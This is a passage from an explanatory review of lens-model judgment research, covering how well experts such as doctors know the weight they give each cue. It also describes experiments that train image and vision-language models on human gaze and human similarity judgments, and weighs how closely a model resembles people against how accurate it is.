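1. They choose the cues to study and prepare a set of cases, real or invented, in which those cues vary. Each case becomes a row of numbers, such as 0.2 for border, 0.3 for colour and 0.9 for age.
2. The specialist judges each case, for example by rating from 0 to 100 how likely she would be to order a biopsy. If she sees some cases twice, the researchers can also measure how consistent she is.
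3. The researchers use multiple regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that come closest to reproducing her ratings.
4. They ask her how much each cue counted, often by having her divide 100 points among the cues, and compare her answer with the fitted weights.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, write the equation for the third step like this:

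Yₛ = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₖXₖ + ε

Yₛ is the specialist's rating of a case, and X₁ to Xₖ are the values of the k cues. Each β is the weight she gives a cue, and ε is the part of her rating that the weighted cues don't account for. If researchers first put all the cues on the same scale, they can compare the weights directly.

The equation can reproduce a judge's ratings without describing her thinking. Harries (1995) calls such a model "paramorphic" in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, a thesis on British general practitioners. The model has the same overall shape as the doctor's policy, but she may reach her decisions by a different process.

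### The lens model equation

The fitted weights show how a judge uses her cues but not whether she uses them well. To find that out, researchers following Brunswik's lens model fit a second equation, which uses the same cues to predict the truth, such as the biopsy result. In 1964, psychologists worked out how a judge's accuracy depends on the two equations:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

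- r is the judge's accuracy, measured as the correlation between her judgments and the truth.
- Re is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth. It is low when the cues contain little information.
- Rs is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts her judgments. It is high when she applies the same weights in every case.
- G is the correlation between the two equations' predictions. It is high when her weights resemble the valid ones.
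- C is the correlation between the two equations' errors. It is above zero when her judgments contain valid information that both equations miss.

The square roots reflect how much of the truth, and of her judgments, the two equations leave unexplained.

Suppose G = 0.9, Re = 0.8, Rs = 0.7 and C = 0.1. The first part of the equation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. The second is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.714 = 0.043. The judge's accuracy is therefore about 0.55.

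Separating these quantities can show that an inaccurate judge isn't at fault. Harries describes a study by Tape and colleagues in which doctors in Illinois, Nebraska and Virginia differed in how accurately they estimated a patient's chance of having pneumonia. There was a similar difference in how well the available information predicted the disease, and it was a poorer guide in Illinois than in the other two states.

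### Models that beat the judge they copy

In the worked example, a program that applied the judge's fitted weights would be more accurate than she is. It would apply them identically every time, so Rs would rise to 1 and the second part of the equation would be zero. The program's accuracy would be G × Re = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, compared with her 0.55.

The program loses any valid information she had that the weighted sum missed, but here that information added only 0.043, while the program's consistency adds 0.216. C would have to be about 0.5 for the judge to do as well as her model.

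In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) set out the conditions under which a model will predict better than the person it copies. He then reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality questionnaire. The models, which were weighted sums of those scores fitted to each psychologist's judgments, were generally more accurate than the psychologists. The psychologists' departures from their models contained some valid information, but usually not enough to make up for their inconsistency.

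Karelaia and Hogarth found the same pattern across 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments. Accuracy averaged 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for models of the judges, while C averaged only 0.05. Many of the judges were novices in laboratories, and *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* warns that earlier reviews failed to correct properly for problems such as measurement error. The size of the models' advantage is therefore uncertain, but the equation explains why models should be more accurate whenever judges are inconsistent and C is small.

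This is encouraging for people who want an AI to reason as an expert does. An AI that used the weights fitted to her decisions would rely on the same cues she does, and would probably outperform her. But that advantage could disappear if the AI used the weights she states instead.

The skin specialist's three sets of weights illustrate this. If her cues vary equally and independently, G is 0.99 for the weights she uses and 0.69 for the weights she states. Suppose again that Re is 0.8 and Rs is 0.7, and that C is zero for simplicity.

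| Who or what judges the moles | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The specialist herself | 0.56 |
| A program using her stated weights | 0.55 |
| A program using her fitted weights | 0.79 |
| A program using the valid weights | 0.80 |

A program built from the specialist's stated weights would be about as accurate as she is, because it would apply a worse rule more consistently. A hospital that compared the two might wrongly conclude that she had described her reasoning well, and it would miss most of the improvement it could have got by building the program from her decisions instead.

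Telling the specialist which weights she uses may not improve her own judgment. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the most effective feedback was information about the task, such as how strongly each cue predicts the truth. Harries cites an experiment by Balzer and colleagues in which adding information about people's own weights did not improve their judgment further.

### What doctors say about their prescribing

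Harries reviewed studies that compared the weights people stated with the weights fitted to their decisions. The average correlation ranged from 0.2 to about 0.7 in the studies she tabulated, and she called people's insight into their own weights moderate. People typically overestimated how much weight they gave minor cues, underestimated how much they gave the few that mattered most, and claimed to use more cues than they did. In a study by Summers and colleagues, 98% of participants reported using all four available cues, but only 26% did.

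Doctors have also misstated how they weigh cues. Kirwan and colleagues had 89 doctors assess patients with rheumatoid arthritis and then state how much weight they gave each cue. For 49 of the doctors, the stated weights predicted their judgments less well than equal weights did.

Noise in the fitted weights could account for part of the mismatch. The doctors in Kirwan and colleagues' study judged 50 cases described by ten cues, which isn't many cases for estimating ten weights. However, in several other studies, the fitted weights predicted judgments of new cases better than the stated weights did. If the mismatch were only noise in the fitted weights, they should not have had that advantage.

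Harries studied GPs' decisions about whether to prescribe drugs to hypothetical patients. Thirty-three doctors made decisions about cholesterol-lowering drugs, 34 about preventing migraine and 12 about hormone replacement therapy. The doctors had 12 or 13 cues available, but on average only four influenced each doctor's decisions. The weights they stated matched the weights fitted to their decisions moderately well, but they overrated certain cues.

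The doctors' stated weights were also more alike than their fitted weights, as one would expect if their statements came partly from shared training. A program built to match several doctors' accounts would therefore make the doctors seem to agree more than they do in practice.

*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) suggests another source for these statements. In one experiment, researchers recorded which cues 30 GPs selected when deciding whether to prescribe. The GPs' ratings of how much each cue influenced them resembled the pattern of cues they had selected, but not the pattern of cues that had affected their decisions. A doctor might check every patient's blood pressure, remember doing so, and call it important, even if it rarely changed what she prescribed.

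If that explanation is right, the doctors knew which information they had attended to but mistook attention for influence. A record of what a doctor looks at may then agree with the weights she reports because both reflect her attention, so their agreement doesn't confirm that she described her weights correctly.

There is less evidence on stockbrokers. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, studied only two, who rated the growth potential of stocks on 11 factors. Both made substantial use of combinations of factors, so the effect of one factor depended on another, which a simple list of weights can't express. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman (1972) took a similar approach in *Analyzing the use of information in investment decision making*. They asked readers to treat their experiment as "a methodological illustration" because of limitations in the participants and the cases. The experiment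 can't support a general claim about how well investment professionals know the weights they use.

### Recognising one's own weights

People might know their weights but be bad at putting them into numbers. Dividing 100 points among a dozen cues is an unfamiliar task, and Harries notes that people are generally poor at judging the strength of correlations. Reilly and Doherty tested this with students who had judged job offers or potential roommates. They showed the students the sets of weights fitted to each person's decisions and asked them to pick out their own. The students succeeded far more often than expected by chance.

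Harries thought this result hard to interpret, because how well people recognise their own weights depends on how similar everyone's weights are. Someone with an unusual preference could recognise her own set from one prominent cue and know little about the rest. The result still shows that people know something about their policies, but not that they know how much each cue matters.

In the other experiment in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 GPs tried to pick out their own policies from sets that included those of other GPs. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than those researchers had fitted to their decisions. Harries's research led her to reject the idea that doctors have full self-insight but cannot put it into words. Knowing which cues they had paid attention to could have helped the GPs recognise both kinds of policy.

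Another way to test people's descriptions of their judgment is to see whether someone else can use them. Harries cites a study by Ekegren in which participants explained their policies to each other well enough for the listener to reproduce their judgments. In a learning experiment by Mathews and colleagues, people who followed others' instructions performed above chance, but always worse than their instructors. A useful description can therefore still leave out part of the skill.

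### Lie detection: better cues than people name

In lie detection, people seem to use better cues than they name. Researchers asked people in 58 countries how liars behave, and in 51 of those countries the most common answer was that liars avoid eye contact. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, compared such beliefs with the cues that correlate with people's judgments. They combined 153 samples of speakers, whose honesty had been judged by 18,837 people in total.

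The table shows how strongly several cues correlated with being judged a liar and with actually lying. A negative number means that people who showed more of the cue seemed more honest, or were more honest.

| Cue | Correlation with being judged a liar | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| Eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Looking away | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Amount of detail | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Plausibility of the story | −0.47 | −0.11 |
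| Seeming inconsistency | 0.49 | 0.19 |

Looking away did make speakers seem dishonest, but 30 of the 66 cues were more strongly related to people's judgments. Across the 57 cues with enough data, those that correlated more with lying also tended to correlate more with being judged a liar (a correlation of 0.59). This correlation was 0.72 in the 25 samples where researchers had measured both relations.

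Yet people detect lies with only 54% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. Hartwig and Bond used the lens model to explain why. Assuming C is zero, they calculated:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The accuracy correlation is only 0.21, mainly because behavioural cues are weak predictors (Re = 0.36). The G of 0.93 suggests that people weight the available cues almost as well as they could.

The 0.93 is uncertain because no study measured it. Hartwig and Bond inferred it from averages from different sets of studies. If C were between 0.02 and 0.06, as it typically is in other kinds of judgment, G would be between 0.73 and 0.86. That would still be a fairly good match, and better than one would expect from people who mainly watched the speaker's eyes.

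Some of the correlations may also arise because the judgment influenced how people perceived the cue. The strongest cue was how competent a speaker seemed (−0.59), but someone who has decided that a speaker is lying may then find him less competent. This is less of a worry in the 56 samples where researchers told speakers whether to show a particular behaviour.

It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from poor self-knowledge. Most studies of stated cues asked people how liars behave in general, while other people made the judgments. Someone can believe that liars look away and still correctly report that she doubted one speaker because his story was implausible. The comparison shows that researchers shouldn't build a lie detector from survey answers, but it is weaker evidence that individuals misdescribe their own judgments.

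Most participants in lie-detection research are students. People who assess credibility for a living are no more accurate than laypeople, but Hartwig and Bond did not test whether professionals use the same cues as laypeople. The two researchers speculated that police and customs officers might rely more on the stereotype of the shifty liar because they think about lying so often. If so, the cues these officers say they use would be closer to the cues they do use, and their judgments would be worse as a result.

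### Evidence that people know their own weights

The strongest evidence that people can report their weights comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Its five studies had 1,144 participants in total, from online samples that matched the US population in age, race and gender.

In three of the studies, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. At the start, the researchers told participants to pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to report it. After making their choices, participants reported how much each attribute had mattered to them and how they had combined the attributes.

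| Choices | Participants | Average correlation between stated and fitted weights | Without people who used a single attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, with the same pairs for everyone | 237 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Homes, with new pairs for each person | 251 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Films | 235 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

About half of the people choosing homes relied on one attribute, which made their weights easy to report. The last column shows that the correlations were nearly as high without these people. The high correlations also weren't due only to people knowing which attributes they had ignored. When Morris and colleagues looked only at each person's three most important attributes, the average correlations were 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42.

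These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home study to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. They predicted 0.44 on average, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80.

In the other two studies, Morris and colleagues made the kind of comparison with observers that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. Each of 421 observers saw all of one earlier participant's choices and tried to work out that person's weights, with a cash bonus for accuracy. The original participants were more accurate even though they had received no such bonus. Their average correlation was higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

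Morris and colleagues think participants probably had introspective access to their weights, because they weren't only repeating what anyone would assume about choosing a home, or inferring their weights from their own choices. Morris and colleagues accept that participants might instead have relied on private knowledge, such as memories of hating a small flat. But participants with more experience of choosing homes or films weren't more accurate, and observers who were demographically similar to the person they were judging did no better than other observers.

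### Did the older studies use the wrong model?

Morris and colleagues argue that earlier research on such choices underestimated people because it assumed that everyone gives each attribute a graded weight and adds up the results. Only 40% of their participants chose this way. The rest used one or more of three shortcuts in their decision-making:

- Some chose by a single attribute.
- Some gave equal weight to every attribute they cared about and ignored the others.
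- Some considered only which option was better on an attribute, and not by how much.

A standard model can make an accurate report look wrong when someone uses the last method. Suppose someone always picks the larger home, whether it is larger by 10 square feet or by 1,000. She truthfully says that only size matters. A standard model assumes that 10 square feet hardly affects her, so it treats many of her choices as random or as driven by other attributes. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting six models to each person's choices and giving more weight to the models that fitted best. The six models covered the possible combinations of the three methods.

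The criticism is sound, but it probably doesn't explain all the earlier results. The first two methods are weighted sums whose weights are zero or equal, so ordinary regression can recover them given enough cases. In a 1989 study that Harries describes, Luckett and Hirst found average correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 between stated and fitted weights. Their task had an official set of weights, which may have made people's own weights easier to report.

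Harries also tested whether linear modelling had caused the mismatch among her GPs and concluded that it had not. In some of the earlier studies she reviewed, researchers let people describe their policies as rules instead of weights, but those rules predicted people's judgments less accurately than a fitted weighted sum did.

### Would experts do as well?

Morris and colleagues studied laypeople choosing what they liked, and self-knowledge could be easier there than in diagnosis. Someone who decides to choose homes by size can do so, and her report then describes a plan she followed. A dermatologist can also plan to judge moles by their borders, but she is trying to get the right answer, and years of seeing which moles turn out to be cancerous may have changed how she judges them without changing the rule she states.

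The attributes were also written out in a table, whereas a dermatologist has to find the cues in an image. She may respond to a pattern she has no word for, as the radiologists who saw a mammogram for half a second apparently did. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when it isn't spelled out.

A list of cues isn't enough to produce good self-knowledge, though. Harries's GPs also worked from listed information, yet they described their weights only moderately well. When asked about their decisions, they may have repeated explicit prescribing rules they had learned, whereas people choosing between imaginary homes had no such rules to repeat. Practice may also have made the doctors' decisions more automatic, as Ericsson and Simon's theory would predict. The two projects used different cues, models and measures of agreement, so comparing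 them can't show which explanation is right.

A better test would repeat Morris and colleagues' design with specialists. Each dermatologist would judge a hundred or more moles and report her weights, and a colleague would try to infer those weights from her decisions. If her report were no more accurate than her colleague's estimate, a hospital that wanted an AI to match her would gain little by asking her for weights. If her report were much more accurate, it should play a larger role in designing the AI.

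Even then, it would matter which dermatologist the hospital asked. Some of Morris and colleagues' participants described their weights almost perfectly, and others did worse than chance. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, including how insightful people considered themselves, reliably predicted who would do well.

### Correlated cues and missing cues

Fitted weights can be wrong too, especially when cues are correlated. If older patients nearly always have more ragged moles, a specialist who relies on age and one who relies on borders will make almost the same decisions. When two cues correlate at 0.9, the margin of error on each weight is about 2.3 times as wide as with unrelated cues. The model may still predict a specialist's decisions well, because shifting weight from one cue to the other barely changes its predictions, but it can't show whether she has correctly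 described how she uses the two cues.

Researchers can separate the effects of correlated cues by inventing cases in which the cues vary independently, such as young patients with very ragged moles and old patients with smooth ones. If a cue's weight is clearly above zero in such cases, changing the cue changes the doctor's answer. But some of the invented patients may be implausible, and she may judge them differently from the patients she sees in her clinic. In Reilly and Doherty's roommate study, stated and fitted weights agreed better when the cues had realistic correlations than when they were independent.

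A model also can't give weight to a cue that researchers left out. Suppose the specialist decides entirely by the patient's age, and age correlates with border raggedness at 0.6. If the researchers record the border but not age, their model will give the border 60% of the weight that age should have had. If she truthfully said that she ignored the border, they would wrongly conclude that she didn't know how she made her decisions.

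In the lens model, a high C can hint that a specialist is using a cue the researchers didn't record, because a missing cue that is both valid and used tends to raise C. Karelaia and Hogarth found that C averaged 0.03 when researchers gave judges the cue values directly, and 0.13 when judges had to work them out for themselves. They took this to mean that the second group was using information the researchers hadn't included. Specialists who read skin images or mammograms also have to work out the cues for themselves. C can also be high because a judge uses the recorded cues in a valid way that a weighted sum can't express. Even when a missing cue is responsible, C doesn't identify it. Researchers have to guess what the specialist might be responding to, measure it and fit the model again.

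## Training models on human gaze and human judgments: controlled comparisons

A program that copies a dermatologist's fitted weights can outperform her, but a modern image model can learn its own cues from labelled pictures without her weights. Requiring such a model to resemble people is an added constraint, and researchers can measure its effect on performance by training the same model with and without human guidance. In the most detailed of these comparisons, a model that learned from every place people looked was much less accurate than one that learned without gaze. Treating gaze as a hint did not reduce accuracy, and it improved the evidence the model cited.

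### Six ways to learn from gaze

In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 58 people across a total of 7,109 trials as they read charts, counted objects or searched crowded pictures. They wanted to teach a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to reason in steps and cite a point in the picture as evidence for each step.

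Eye movements don't come with written reasoning, so in most versions of the training a larger model wrote it. The larger model received each picture and question but not the correct answer, and the team threw out drafts that reached a wrong answer or contradicted themselves. A smaller model, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), then learned to imitate the remaining drafts. The six versions differed in how they used gaze:

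- No gaze: the larger model worked from the picture and question alone.
- Every fixation: it had to write a step for each place where the person had looked.
- Shuffled fixations: it did the same with fixations from a different trial.
- Chosen subset: it could leave out fixations but could not cite any other point.
- Loose guide: it received the fixations as hints about where to find evidence, and could ignore them or cite other points.
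- Raw gaze and speech: the larger model played no part. Participants had thought aloud, and the smaller model learned to imitate their transcribed words mixed with the coordinates of their fixations.

In tests, the smaller model was given only a picture and a question. The table shows its average accuracy on six sets of questions after this imitation training, and again after reinforcement learning on new questions, with rewards almost entirely for correct answers. "Gaze match" measures how well the points a model cited predict where people looked. A score of 0 is no better than random guessing, and a score of 1 means that predictions from the cited points gave people's actual fixations about twice the probability that guessing would. Using one half of the human fixations to predict the other half gave a score of 1.97.

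| Training | Accuracy after imitation | Gaze match | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Gaze match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.5% | 0.46 | – | – |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Shuffled fixations | 55.8% | 0.01 | not tested | not tested |
| Chosen subset | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Loose guide | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |
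| Raw gaze and speech | 50.2% | 0.96 | 63.3% | 1.02 |

After imitation training, the model that learned from every fixation matched human gaze best but was no more accurate than the one that learned from the wrong fixations. People look at a spot for many reasons, such as ruling something out or refreshing their memory, and a model may not need those steps. The model trained on every fixation kept returning to places it had already cited, which often led to confusion and loops.

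The loose guide produced the most accurate model, but gaze accounted for little of the improvement. That model gained 9.8 points over the original, and the no-gaze model gained 8.7 just by imitating the larger model's reasoning. When the team gave the larger model shuffled fixations as a loose guide, accuracy fell to 63.4%. Accuracy was therefore about two points higher with fixations from the right trial than with fixations from the wrong one, and about one point higher than with no fixations.

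Reinforcement learning removed even that advantage, and the two models tied at 68.8%. The guided model still matched human gaze more closely, although the rewards did not depend on gaze. The no-gaze model's gaze match rose from 0.71 to 0.99 during this stage. On these tasks, training a model to answer correctly was enough to move it towards the evidence people look at.

The lasting benefit was better evidence. For 1,500 questions, Sarch and colleagues had another AI model check one cited point and the claim attached to it in each model's answer. An answer passed if the claim was true and the point was on or near the right thing. After reinforcement learning, 74.9% of the guided model's answers passed, compared with 70.5% of the no-gaze model's. Two people also judged 100 of the outputs, and they agreed with the AI's verdicts on 86 and 84 of them, respectively.

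A user who checks the guided model's evidence should therefore find somewhat fewer mistakes, but she still can't tell whether that evidence produced the answer. The test compared the points the model cited as its cues with the picture, not with the cues it used.

The two models also reached the same accuracy in different ways. The guided model explored more of the picture before answering, while the no-gaze model more often checked an answer it had already reached.

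### Why the raw recordings did worst

The model trained on raw gaze and speech ended the first stage less accurate than the original model. This comparison can't establish that people's accounts of their reasoning are misleading. Some participants explained themselves at length and others said little, and the team inserted their words between lists of coordinates. The other versions used fluent reasoning from the larger model, with the faulty drafts removed. A fairer test would rewrite each participant's reasons in equally clear prose without changing the cues they named.

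Spoken reasoning can be useful for training when it is better organized and has been corrected. Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, asked 501 radiologists and trainees to explain their thinking about chest X-rays while tracing the relevant areas with a cursor. The participants followed a loose structure and corrected their own transcripts. Training on these records made models more accurate at classifying disease. This improvement doesn't prove the participants described their thinking correctly, because a model can learn from a sound textbook reason even if the person who gave it had relied on something else.

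Another of Sarch and colleagues' comparisons has a confound. The larger model wrote the "every fixation" and "chosen subset" reasoning in three stages, but the "loose guide" and "no gaze" reasoning in one, so some of the loose guide's advantage over the chosen subset may come from the simpler procedure. The fairest comparison is between the loose guide and no gaze, where the main difference was whether the larger model received the fixations.

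The team repeated parts of the experiment with two other small models. Using gaze as a loose guide again worked best, followed by using the chosen subset of fixations and then using every fixation. These repeats didn't include a version without gaze, so they support using gaze selectively but don't show that using it is better than leaving it out.

### Learning from radiologists' gaze

Reading charts and counting objects take no special training. A radiologist's gaze might help a model more, because she knows where disease tends to appear. Trials with chest X-rays have had mixed results.

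Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *GazeRIB*, used gaze recordings from five radiologists and three trainees, who each read the same 80 X-rays up to nine times. For every reading, the team blacked out the parts of the X-ray that the reader hadn't looked at. They trained seven kinds of network on these images to grade the severity of lung disease, then tested them on 2,897 ordinary X-rays from other patients and on two outside collections.

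The table shows the average change, in percentage points, compared with networks that had no gaze data. The F1 score is higher when a network finds more of the cases of each grade and raises fewer false alarms. The ranking score is the chance that a network rates an abnormal X-ray above a normal one.

| Whose gaze | F1 score, same health system | Ranking score, first outside collection | Ranking score, second outside collection |
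|---|---|---|---|
| One reader (average) | +1.87 | +0.03 | −1.40 |
| Three trainees | +5.85 | +1.93 | −0.45 |
| Five radiologists | +5.39 | +1.96 | −0.95 |
| All eight | +7.47 | +4.24 | +0.75 |

Training on a single reader's gaze produced no statistically significant gain in F1. Training on the gaze of groups of readers produced gains on the internal test data and the first external dataset, but no group's gaze made a statistically significant difference on the second. Results also varied by network type, and one of the seven networks, a vision transformer, did worse on every measure when trained on gaze.

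Even the gains may not come from gaze. Kittisut and colleagues retrained all of each gaze-guided network but only the final part of each comparison network, so they can't separate the effects of gaze and extra training. Extra training can't be the full explanation, because the single-reader networks had it too and gained little. But the groups of readers also supplied several times as many training images as the single readers. Blacking out each X-ray based on where someone had looked on a different one, a control similar to Sarch and colleagues' shuffling, would help show whether it mattered where the readers looked.

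Training on the gaze of five radiologists didn't improve a network more than training on the gaze of three trainees, though a single group of each kind is weak evidence on whether gaze passes on expertise. Of the eight readers, the one whose gaze helped most on images from the same source as the training data also produced the worst results on both outside collections. A hospital therefore couldn't use a test on its own patients to pick the best radiologist to copy.

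Radiologists also differ in where they look. When two of Kittisut and colleagues' readers viewed the same X-ray, the areas they looked at had an average overlap of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), five radiologists each read 41 X-rays, and the correlations between their gaze paths averaged 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. If pooled gaze helps because it covers what any one reader misses, the best model won't closely resemble any single reader.

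A program can also use a radiologist's gaze without learning to imitate it. *FixationFormer* (Beckmann and Risse, 2026) gave a program the X-ray and a record of a radiologist's eye movements for every case, including the test cases. In the better of two versions, gaze raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.1% on one set of X-rays and from 64.9% to 70.1% on another. On a third set, accuracy was 86.3% without gaze and 85.0% or 86.4% with it, depending on the version.

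This program uses the radiologist's gaze as an additional cue. Beckmann and Risse also trained a version on the eye movements alone, without the X-ray. It chose correctly among three diagnoses 60% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The way radiologists look at an X-ray evidently contains some information about the diagnosis, but a program that needs this information can't work until a radiologist has looked at the X-ray.

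Other researchers guide a network's attention, meaning how much weight it gives each part of an image. *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Shu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) combined human guidance with a second training goal that needed no human input. The resulting network was more accurate than networks trained by two earlier guided methods, and its attention was closer to experts', but the second goal may account for some of the improvement.

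*CAMAL* (2026) reports that guiding a model's attention with outlines of the relevant parts of each image mainly improved where the model attended, while gains in accuracy were "more modest and context-dependent". People often look at places that turn out not to matter, a weakness of gaze data that outlines avoid by marking where the evidence is.

### Accuracy and likeness across many models

Researchers can also compare existing models, rather than train one to be more like people, to see whether the more accurate ones are more human-like. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 image-recognition networks in this way. The human data came mostly from an online game in which people clicked the parts of a picture they thought mattered for recognising an object. Players tended to choose parts such as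 an animal's face or the blade of a shovel.

To find which parts of an image mattered to a network, Fel and colleagues calculated how much a small change to each pixel would affect its answer. They then compared the resulting maps with people's clicks, on a scale where 100% is the typical agreement between groups of people.

| Network | Accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate (ConvNext) | 85.8% | 22% |
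| Much less accurate (BagNet33) | 63% | 22% |

The most human-like network scored 38% for agreement with people, and among more accurate networks, agreement tended to fall as accuracy rose. Even low scores may overstate how closely the networks match people, because objects are usually near the middle of a photograph. Only half the networks agreed with people better than a single average map that mostly marked the centre and was used for every picture.

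Clicks record the cues people say they use. To test how people use the clicked parts, Fel and colleagues also gave 199 people about half a second to say whether a picture showed an animal, with only some of those parts visible. They found the same trade-off with accuracy.

A later paper, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), extends the finding to the brain. For years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also tended to better predict how neurons in a monkey's visual system respond to pictures. The paper reports that this trend reversed once networks passed about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test. One network from 2023 recognised objects better than people do but predicted the neurons' responses no better than a network from 2019.

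Linsley and colleagues think that newer networks rely on cues people don't use, including background textures and watermarks. A watermark is probably a shortcut, but they suggest that some of these unfamiliar strategies could be very useful for analysing medical images.

Linsley and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that models have become more human-like by another measure, with their errors growing more like people's as accuracy improved. Both trends can be real, since a model and a person can make the same errors while using different cues.

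The trade-off between accuracy and likeness is also a pattern across models that differ in size, design and training data. It doesn't show that making a particular model more human-like would make it less accurate. Fel and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to a network's training:

Total penalty = penalty for wrong answers + λ × difference from people's maps

The number λ sets how much the difference from people counts. Four networks trained this way became both more accurate and more human-like than their ordinary versions. Linsley and colleagues report that the method also made networks better at predicting the activity of monkeys' neurons. So ordinary training may lead networks away from human cues even when following those cues would help. But the four didn't include the most accurate network in the comparison, so it is unclear whether the best networks could also become more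 human-like without losing accuracy.

### Matching people's judgments of similarity

A model can learn from people's judgments even if they don't explain them or know where they looked. For example, researchers can show people three pictures, ask which is the odd one out, and train the model to organise its internal representations so that it makes the same choices.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, worked out why likeness at this level might help. Imagine a teacher who describes a new object by saying which of two familiar objects it resembles more. A student who judges similarity differently will misunderstand some share of these answers, written ε. The useful information in each answer, in bits, is:

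C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

If teacher and student always agree, each answer carries one bit. If they disagree 10% of the time, each answer carries 0.53 bits, so the student needs almost twice as many. At 50% disagreement, the answers carry no information. At 90%, they carry 0.53 bits again, because the student can learn to reverse them.

The theory predicts that models very similar to people, or very different from them, will learn better from a few examples than models in between. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found this pattern in 491 image models, which they compared with over 425,000 human judgments. The human-like models also performed better on sketches and other unusual pictures, even after controlling for differences in ordinary accuracy.

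In the theory, though, a "very unlike" model reliably reverses people's judgments. A model whose judgments were unrelated to people's would disagree with them 50% of the time, the level at which learning is hardest. Judging things in an unfamiliar way is therefore not an advantage in itself. The study also compared existing models, so the human-like ones may have had some other strength. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that similarity to humans is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary.

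The benefit also depends on the teacher being right. Sucholutsky and Griffiths imagine a sixteenth-century alchemist who struggles to learn from a modern chemist because the two understand materials so differently. A student who thought like the alchemist would learn quickly from him, but she would learn his mistaken ideas about materials.

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) adjusted a large model to reproduce people's odd-one-out choices, used it to generate similar judgments about many more pictures, and trained other models to match those judgments. Before this training, one model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because they had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed lizards closer to other animals.

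The training improved the models' performance as well as their likeness to humans. When the models had only one labelled example of each category to learn from, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 tests. It also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs that image models tend to get wrong. These figures compare models before and after the extra training, which also passed on some of what the large model had learned, so the human judgments may not account for all of the improvement.

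People's judgments are reliable here because nearly everyone knows that a lizard is an animal. Dermatologists' judgments about which moles belong together could be less reliable. Dermatologists wouldn't have to explain their judgments to train a model to match them, but the model could still learn any mistakes they make in grouping moles.

### When likeness costs accuracy

Human guidance replaces some of the cues a model would have found with cues people favour, so its effect on accuracy depends on which cues are better. The skin specialist's weights show how the same guidance could help one program and harm another. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that the cues vary equally and independently and that the best possible accuracy at a new clinic is 0.80.

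| Program | Accuracy at the new clinic |
|---|---|
| Valid weights | 0.80 |
| Halfway between the valid weights and her stated weights | 0.73 |
| Her stated weights | 0.55 |
| Half its weight on the valid cues, half on a shortcut | 0.42 |

The last program gives half its weight to border, colour and age, in their valid proportions, and half to a cue that is useless at the new clinic. Copying the specialist's stated weights would improve it, even though she describes her own judgment badly. But if a program already had the valid weights, moving it halfway towards her stated weights would lower its accuracy from 0.80 to 0.73. Moving it halfway towards the weights she actually uses would barely lower its accuracy, because those are close to the valid ones.

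This could explain why resemblance helps in some studies and not others. A model with one example per category has little chance to find good cues, so it benefits from people's sense of which things are alike. After training on thousands of questions, a model can find good cues by itself, and Sarch and colleagues' loose guide no longer made the model more accurate. The guide still made the model's evidence easier to check, which matters to a doctor deciding whether to accept a diagnosis.

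The evidence doesn't show that human-like models must be less accurate. The clearest loss of accuracy came from making a model account for every place people looked, including places that contributed nothing to the answer. Training a model to match people's judgments of similarity, or guiding it towards useful parts of a picture, often improved accuracy or left it unchanged.

Most of these human data came from laypeople recognising everyday objects, where human cues are usually sound. Experts who misreport their cues pose a harder problem, and none of these studies trained one model on the cues experts state and another on the cues their decisions reveal. Chanda and colleagues could run this comparison with their dermatologists. They already have the features the dermatologists marked as reasons for each diagnosis, and could estimate which features the dermatologists actually use by altering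 the images and seeing which changes alter the diagnoses. If the model trained on the cues they actually use found more melanomas in new patients, the difference would measure how much accuracy a hospital loses by training on the cues its experts state.

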